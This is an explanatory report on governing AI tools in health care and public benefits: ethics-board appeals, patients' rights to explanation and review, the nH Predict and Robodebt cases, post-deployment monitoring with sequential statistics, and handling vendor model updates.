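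The UK offers a formal appeal and makes it harder for applicants to shop around for a lenient committee. Under the UK Health Departments' *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), a managed process allocates each application to a committee. Committees may not charge fees, so they have no financial reason to be lenient. For drug trials, the 2004 text of *Schedule 4 Appeal Against Unfavourable Ethics Committee Opinion* lets a national authority send a refused application to a second committee that it chooses or appoint a panel. The authority can also turn down an appeal it considers unfounded.

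Some institutions allow appeals only on narrow grounds. The University of Cambridge's *Ethics review appeals procedure* gives researchers ten working days to appeal and does not accept disagreement alone as a reason. After that, researchers with important new information must go back to the first committee. SAMAREC (2026), the South African Medical Association's research ethics committee, does not treat an appeal as a new review. These limits protect the first decision, but a board that followed its procedure but reasoned badly might never have to correct itself. The University of Bath's *Research ethics committee review appeals procedure* is broader and lets a researcher argue that the changes a committee wants are disproportionate.

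Any appeal by applicants makes approval more likely, for bad tools as well as good ones. Suppose a dangerous proposal has a one in five chance of getting past each board, and the boards decide independently. An applicant who may try five boards has a 67 percent chance of approval, compared with 36 percent for an applicant allowed a single appeal to a second board. But if each board also wrongly refuses one good proposal in five, that single appeal cuts wrong refusals from 20 to 4 percent.

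A few rules keep most of that benefit while limiting the danger. The applicant gets one appeal and does not choose the panel. The panel sees the original file and the first board's reasons, and must say what the board got wrong before approving the tool.

The digital department of the four-hospital group appeals against the second refusal to let the records assistant compare medicine lists. It argues that the trial with pharmacists was too small to count against the tool, and that the vendor has now fixed the fault with injected drugs. The panel rejects the first argument because the board had already weighed it. The fix is new information, so the panel sends it back to the board as a fresh application, with the test on 300 new patients that the board had already required.

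### When staff or the public challenge an approval

People who bear the risk of a tool rarely have a similar right to appeal. The UK allows appeals only against unfavourable opinions. Members of the public may watch a committee meeting if the chair and the applicant agree, but they do not see the application and may not join the discussion. In the US, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 calls for public feedback, which federal agencies must use in their decisions about the AI, but they do not have to reopen an approval.

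If only applicants can appeal, appeals can only turn refusals into approvals. The main argument against letting others appeal is that one determined opponent could delay every tool the hospital wants. This is a good reason not to switch a tool off whenever someone objects. SAMAREC's own decisions, for example, stay in force during an appeal unless its chair or appeals committee rules otherwise. The coordinator can also dismiss an objection that repeats an earlier one without new facts.

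The four-hospital group sets no deadline for objections, because some risks appear only once people use a tool. It also publishes each approval two weeks before the tool goes live. Staff can train during those two weeks, so the wait need not delay the launch.

A night nurse soon uses this right. The board had approved the records assistant on the understanding that nurses could open the source of every statement, but the links do not work on the shared tablets that two wards use at night. Her manager tells her to report the problem to the computer helpdesk, which puts it in a queue. She then writes to one of the board's outside members, as the rules allow, and the chair suspends the assistant on those two wards until the links work.

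### What a patient or claimant can demand

Memorandum M-25-21 requires US agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency may extend an existing appeals process to cover AI, and should not burden people unnecessarily. The memorandum's minimum practices do not require agencies to tell people that AI played a part in a decision, although the 2024 memorandum it replaced required notice of adverse decisions that resulted from AI. The current memorandum mentions notice mainly for pilot programs, in which people should be able to opt in or out "when possible".

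The EU's AI Act goes further on notice and explanation. Deployers of the systems it lists as high-risk must inform people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person seriously harmed by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right depends on the Act's high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. It also covers only an explanation, so a person who wants the decision changed must rely on another law.

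Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

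An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender would not be able to.

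The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it does not settle how the law treats a benefits officer who relies on software inside one agency. But a court could apply the same reasoning to an officer who signs whatever the software proposes. The joint board's rule that officers record their decision before they see a draft letter would help the agency show that a person made the decision.

None of these rights helps a person who does not know there is anything to appeal. The joint board has already required letters to name the officer and mention the AI. It now adds four items:

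- the specific reason for the refusal, with any figures behind it
- a list of the evidence the officer used, including any AI summary
- how to appeal, by when, and where to get free help
- whether payments continue during the appeal

The reason matters most, because a wrong one, like those in some of the joint board's test letters, would misdirect the claimant's appeal. Since January 2026, a similar rule has required US Medicare Advantage insurers to give specific reasons when they refuse to authorise care, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage denials hit six year high*.

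Patients get no decision letter when a nurse relies on an AI handoff summary. The four-hospital group therefore keeps each summary in the patient's chart, labelled as AI-written, where the patient can read it and ask for a correction.

### What happens when people appeal

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare. They often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials. These figures cover all denials, whether or not the insurer used AI.

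Newer data show a similar pattern. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in 2025. This may not be an improvement on 2024, because the two analyses cover different insurers and requests.

The results depend heavily on the type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two reports by the health department's inspector general on care after a hospital stay:

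| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

A careful first decision can still be reversed, for example if the doctor left out a document and supplied it on appeal. Insurers also have a reason to reverse their own denials. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's quality rating. Private Medicaid plans and plans on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review, and they overturned only 47 and 43 percent of appealed denials, respectively. The inspector general has suggested that the outside review may explain part of this gap. The benefits agency copies the automatic review by sending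 any refusal that its second officer upholds to the tribunal, unless the claimant objects.

Even a successful appeal can leave a person worse off. An initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five or six days on average. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) reports that the chair of a nursing-home association said he had helped residents of his own homes appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". Nursing homes earn money from longer stays, but an insurer that keeps issuing denials after losing 12 appeals in a row is not using the results to correct its decisions.

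### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, makes a similar complaint about an algorithm called nH Predict. It estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

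The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment, which UnitedHealth denies. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a UnitedHealth spokesperson said that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

Medicare patients must normally finish a four-level appeals process before they can sue, and none of these plaintiffs had. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) excused them. They had alleged that UnitedHealth answered each successful appeal with a new denial, and paid the few claims that got close to the end so that no case could reach a court. The judge had to treat these allegations as true at that stage, and concluded that they would make the appeals process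 futile. He dismissed five of the seven legal claims but let the two based on the insurance contract proceed, because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

Humana, which faces a similar suit, argues instead in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that plaintiffs who won their appeals cannot call the process futile. That would be convincing if a win lasted, but a patient who wins an appeal can get another denial days later. Even if she wins every time, the process does not protect her from further denials.

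The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over its internal AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict and the names of the board's members, but not the source code. Members of any review board should expect that a court may read their reasons.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes a dispute in August 2026 over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

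### How many refusals were wrong?

Potter explains that the 90 percent error rate news reports often give for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, so the reversal rate is almost no evidence of how often the other denials were wrong.

The benefits agency in the invented case has the same problem on a smaller scale. Of the first 1,000 refusals that officers make with the assistant's summaries, claimants appeal 100 and win 80. If those appeals were all decided correctly, at least 80 of the 1,000 refusals, or 8 percent, were wrong. If all 900 refusals that nobody appealed were also wrong, the total is 980, or 98 percent. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range, because people who appeal differ from people who do not. They may have stronger cases,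 or just better health and a relative who can fill in forms.

The same calculation for Medicare Advantage in 2024 puts the share of denials that were wrongful between 9 and 98 percent, or about 380,000 to 4 million denials. The figures in the nH Predict complaint give a range of 0.18 to 99.98 percent.

A random audit narrows the range quickly. The agency draws 100 of the 900 unappealed refusals at random, and experienced officers decide them again without seeing the original decision or the AI summary. They also phone the claimants to ask for missing documents, as an appeal officer would. They find that 20 of the 100 refusals were wrong. The estimate is then:

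share of refusals that were wrong = (refusals overturned on appeal + unappealed refusals × share wrong in the audit) ÷ all refusals

This gives (80 + 900 × 0.20) ÷ 1,000, or 26 percent. With a sample of 100, the true share of wrong refusals among the 900 is probably between 13 and 29 percent, so the overall figure is probably between about 20 and 34 percent. At three hours a file, the audit takes 300 hours.

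The audit does not show that the assistant caused the errors, so the agency audits another 100 unappealed refusals, which officers had made without summaries, and finds 17 wrong. The difference between 20 and 17 could easily be chance. Most of the problem seems to lie in how the agency decides claims, and the agency would not have discovered this by testing the software alone.

### Getting the results back to the board

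Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when errors do not reach anyone who can stop them. From 2013 to 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often without human review. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it. Many notices went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, so they missed the deadline to appeal. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and found 93 percent were wrong. In 2022 it agreed to a $20 million settlement.

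Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months and claimed benefits in the next six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise.

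Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither challenged his ruling in a higher forum nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not rely on the ruling. Robodebt continued until November 2019, and in 2020 the government said it would refund 470,000 debts.

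The joint board requires the benefits agency to report every successful appeal and every error found by the audit, along with the cause of each. The officer who corrects the decision records whether the error came from the AI summary, the letter, a missing document, or the first officer's reading of the rules. If the tribunal rules that a method is unsound, the agency must tell the board within five working days and publish the ruling without the claimant's name.

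In the first report, 7 of the 20 wrong refusals found in the audit have the same cause. The summaries had left out evidence from physiotherapists and community nurses because the agency's filing system stores it under "other correspondence". The vendor can correct this for new claims. The board also has the agency find every refused claim that included such evidence and decide it again without waiting for an appeal.

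## Watching approved uses and withdrawing approval

The benefits agency learned that its summaries left out physiotherapists' evidence only because it kept checking decisions after approval. A board tests one version of a tool with the cases and staff of a few months, and all three change over time.

A hospital may open a stroke unit or redesign its notes, so that the tool has to process charts unlike those it was tested on. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, tell users to expect even an unchanged AI tool to get worse as equipment and patients change. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that this expectation does not apply straightforwardly to general-purpose models. It recommends monitoring them by capability, so that a weakness in summarising one kind of document prompts a check of every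 task that relies on summarising.

Users' habits change too. A nurse who opened every source link in the first week may open hardly any by the sixth month, so more errors reach patients even if the tool makes no more than before.

Vendors also replace models, sometimes without telling anyone. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated versions, but only five documented a way to stay on one. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the company was running the model described in its safety documents. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several versions of its model since May 2024. A company can also change the hidden instructions or filters around a model without changing the model itself.

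### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released a model in 2018 that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers then tested it on admitted patients and reported the results in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. At standard alert settings, it caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, although doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection.

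In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not 82 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 84 percent for the old version. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

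The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60 percent of cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At that detection rate, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients developed sepsis. Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate whole hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found excellent performance per hospital stay, but about 24 false alerts for every true one when each prediction was counted separately.

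The first version's poor results show how long a weak tool can stay in use when hospitals do not measure its performance. They are not evidence of drift, since the tool may have performed badly in those hospitals from the start. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the old one. Some of the latter may have tested it locally and found it good enough, but Epic's count does not show how many.

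### A monitoring plan

Most published guidance concentrates on the period before launch. *Frameworks for procurement, integration, monitoring, and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools* (Khan, Hoodbhoy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 frameworks for hospital AI. Of these, 84 percent covered planning and 60 percent covered monitoring or evaluation, but only 24 percent covered acting on the results. Practice probably lags behind the guidance. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 9 of 39 sources described monitoring methods that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites another in which 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

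Stanford Health Care has a more complete method, which Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe. It covers whether the system is running properly, whether its output is still accurate, and whether it still benefits anyone. Each plan names the measures, the review dates, the person who must act and the action to take. The four-hospital group writes a similar plan for nursing handoffs:

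| Part of the plan | Rule for nursing handoffs |
|---|---|
| Measures | Serious errors; share of summaries in which nurses open a source; preparation time; outages and helpdesk tickets |
| Sampling | 100 handoffs a month, drawn at random in weekly batches, with extra cases wherever graders suspect a problem |
| Thresholds | A limit on serious errors, fixed before launch; an immediate stop if a summary contains another patient's data or proposes a dose |
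| Person who acts | The named senior doctor, or a deputy at night, can switch the tool off alone; only the board can allow it back |
| Incident reports | A confidential button on every summary; the coordinator reads reports each working day |
| Expiry | Twelve months after first live use, unless the department reapplies with the year's results |

The immediate stops are based on an idea in *Policy Cards* (2025), whose sample rules for a triage agent count even one diagnosis made by the agent alone as a critical failure. The idea of using helpdesk tickets comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also suggests tracking near misses and clusters of cases in which clinicians overrule the tool. A fall in the use of source links would be a sign to the group that nurses have stopped checking, possibly months before an error harms someone.

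Grading 100 handoffs a month takes two clinicians a combined 67 hours or so each month and costs about $80,000 a year. This is affordable for a tool that saves about $125,000 worth of nurses' time a month, but many hospitals would struggle to find the clinicians. According to an article from IHI, a health-care improvement institute, most health systems do not yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively.

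A second AI model could grade every handoff cheaply, but its developer may change that model too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the AI grader regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already graded. Clinicians should also keep reviewing fresh cases, including ones the AI grader passed, because it may miss a whole type of harm.

### Keeping work going without the tool

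A senior doctor will hesitate to switch off a tool if nurses have no other way to hand over 30 patients. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) therefore treats fallback methods as necessary alongside monitoring. The four-hospital group keeps its one-page handoff template on every ward, and each ward uses it without the assistant for one shift a month. New nurses learn the template first. The contract also requires the vendor to keep the previous model version available for 90 days after an update, so the group can go back to it.

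The benefits agency needs standard letters that officers can fill in by hand, and enough people to read files without summaries. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* advises public agencies to plan a tool's retirement in advance, including what happens to its data and how they will tell the people affected.

### How bad must the results be?

The hospital board originally told the senior doctor to switch the assistant off if serious errors exceeded 3 percent in a monthly sample. With 100 handoffs a month, four errors would be enough. The group's statistician points out that if the true error rate is 1 percent, as the first test suggested, there is about a 20 percent chance that the doctor would have to switch the assistant off within a year through bad luck alone. If the true rate is exactly 3 percent, the doctor would almost certainly have to do so within that time.

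The boards that monitor clinical trials have the same problem, because each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm one time in 20. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) puts the chance at about 14 percent for five such tests on accumulating data and 19 percent for ten.

Pocock's correction requires stronger evidence each time the data are analysed. With five analyses, each must reach the 1.58 percent significance level to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5 percent. Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. The last of five analyses passed the 5 percent level but not the stricter one, so he called the apparent advantage of one combination "interesting but inconclusive".

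Another method, by O'Brien and Fleming, is very strict early and more lenient at the end. A kidney trial described in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* planned three looks at the data, at significance levels of 0.15, 1.81 and 4.37 percent. Allowing for an early stop raised the number of patients needed only slightly, from 546 for a single analysis to 560.

These group-sequential methods suit the benefits agency's comparison of officers with and without AI summaries, which has a fixed end. The joint board plans five looks at the data over the eight months. At the fourth look, among claimants who need an interpreter, officers have refused 44 percent of the 1,280 claims they decided with summaries and 40 percent of the 1,280 they decided without them. The difference is significant at the 5 percent level but not at the 1.58 percent level, so the comparison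 continues. By the end, the rates are 42 and 40 percent, a gap that chance could easily explain.

### A running score for the hospital assistant

Monitoring of the hospital assistant has no planned end, and the board may want to check the data the morning after an incident. Anytime-valid statistical methods allow this because they keep the chance of a false alarm below a set limit no matter how often the board checks.

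Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply these methods to AI audits in which testers choose the next case in light of the last. The simplest version compares two explanations of each result. For the hospital assistant, one is that the serious error rate is 3 percent, the highest the board will accept, and the other is that it has risen to 6 percent. The score starts at 1, and graders update it after every handoff:

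new score = old score × (chance of this result at a 6 percent error rate ÷ chance of it at 3 percent)

A serious error multiplies the score by 0.06 ÷ 0.03, or 2. A handoff without one multiplies it by 0.94 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.97. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who bets at fair odds that the tool is failing. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. Likewise, if the true error rate is 3 percent or lower, the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20.

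A long run with few errors makes a new fault slower to detect. After 300 handoffs with three errors, the score is about 0.0007, and a new fault would need to cause many more errors to bring it back up. Zhou and colleagues solve this by spreading the bet over many possible starting dates. The group takes a simpler approach, starting a new score each quarter. Because four scores a year would mean four chances of a false alarm, it raises the limit from 20 to 80, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm for the year at 5 percent.

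In the third quarter, graders find five serious errors in the first 40 handoffs. The score reaches about 11, which is above the group's lower limit of 10 and calls for a closer look but not a shutdown. Four of the five errors come from one hospital, which has just changed its template for night notes. The graders take their next 20 handoffs from that hospital and find four more errors. The score rises to about 103, and the senior doctor switches off AI handoffs there. The assistant had been missing allergies because the new template put them in a different field.

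Focusing the sample on a suspect hospital would make an ordinary average misleading. The running score remains valid because it tests the claim that no sizeable group of handoffs has an error rate above 3 percent.

Zhou and colleagues tried their methods on an AI tool that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its answers matched those of human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent in its worst category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the best version of the test needed fewer cases than fixed sampling plans to show that the tool fell below an 83 percent standard. In simulations, an auditor given the fault's location in advance needed only about 15 to 25 cases. Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it, because a weak auditor may have sampled the wrong categories.

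The running score is also slow to detect small changes. If errors rose to 10 percent, the score would take a little over 100 handoffs on average to reach 80. If they rose to 6 percent, it would take more than 350, which is over a quarter's worth at the normal sampling rate. The lower limit partly makes up for this by prompting graders to collect more cases.

### When the vendor changes the model

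Boeing's expansion of the 737 MAX software shows the danger of relying on an old assessment after a system changes. The safest response to an update is a full re-review. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating every pre-launch test whenever a developer refines a model. A full re-review of the hospital assistant's two approved tasks would cost $12,000 in board time and $40,000 in grading. With an update every two months, that would come to $312,000 a year, and the board might start refusing updates that would have made the assistant safer.

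A fixed regression test is much cheaper. Graders run the same charts through each version and check whether past faults have returned. But the charts gradually stop resembling those of patients now on the wards, and the test cannot reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for.

The third option is to approve some changes in advance. Under the FDA's guidance of August 2025, a device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and the tests each must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU has no equivalent pathway, although its AI Act has a related provision for changes that a provider documents beforehand.

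A hospital cannot copy this exactly, because it does not know what the vendor will change. It can specify the results an update must achieve. The four-hospital group allows an update to handoffs to go live without a board vote if it meets three conditions:

- It repeats no serious error from a fixed set of 150 old charts.
- It makes no more than three serious errors in 100 new handoffs that staff do not see.
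- It adds no features, data or actions.

The two tests cost about $9,000 per update. A version with a 6 percent error rate would still pass the second test about 14 percent of the time, so graders double their live sample for the following month. The group also reruns part of the fixed set every week, in case the vendor has changed something without notice.

Afdideh and colleagues go further and automate the decision with a system called AEGIS, which assigns each new version of a medical model to one of four categories. In their sepsis example, it rejects a version that catches less than 65 percent of cases. It calls for clinical review if the share is below 66 percent or clearly below the original model's. It gives conditional approval if incoming patients have changed moderately, and otherwise approves the version. A separate alarm covers the version already in use, because an unsafe model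 in use calls for quick action as well as concern about the new version.

In the sepsis test, AEGIS approved the first six versions, which used real data from one hospital. The researchers then constructed five more situations to trigger particular decisions, and AEGIS made those decisions. This shows that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are good. In one round, it sent for review a model that caught 70.2 percent of cases. In the next, it approved one that caught 69.7 percent, because the full system handles an extreme shift in the data differently. A board would want to discuss that choice before automating it.

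In a second test, which used real differences between groups of brain scans, AEGIS approved five of 12 updates and rejected the other seven. When tested on a switch from one hospital's patients to another's, it detected the change every time with batches of 500 patients but never with batches of 100, so a small hospital would need to pool several months of data. No clinic has used AEGIS to make decisions, and its thresholds are only examples. It also needs cases with known answers, which a chat assistant rarely provides.

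### Why withdrawal is harder than refusal

Documented withdrawals for poor performance are rare. Liao and colleagues report no case in which UW Health removed a tool because of errors, but they do report replacing older models with better ones, which is probably the most common way weak tools go out of use. The four withdrawals at the Department of Veterans Affairs concerned compliance with federal rules, not evidence of harm. Documented cases may be rare partly because the tools work well, but hospitals that do not measure performance also have nothing to report.

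Withdrawing approval is harder than refusing it because people have come to depend on the tool. A hospital may have changed its staffing, and nurses may be out of practice at the old method. The department has to show that a tool is safe enough before it is approved, but afterwards anyone who wants it withdrawn usually has to show that it is not, often without a comparison group because every ward now uses it. Keyes and colleagues add that parts of a large organisation may disagree about what counts as success.

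Withdrawal can also do harm. In the four-hospital group's trial, slightly fewer serious errors reached the next shift with the assistant than without it, so withdrawing it over a false alarm could expose patients to more errors and take up nurses' time. This is a good reason to withdraw a tool from only one task or hospital where possible, as the senior doctor did after the template change.

When an approval has an expiry date, the department must justify the tool again to keep using it. Board members may still be reluctant to admit that they approved a bad tool, so the hospital board asks one of the two members who voted against the assistant to lead the annual review.

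The benefits agency's permission to use summaries expires when the eight-month comparison ends. The agency asks the joint board for an indefinite extension because it has already transferred the two clerks who used to index claim files. The comparison showed no clear harm, but the board had approved only a trial. The board grants a 60-day extension, during which the agency must submit a full application and process one week's claims without the summaries.
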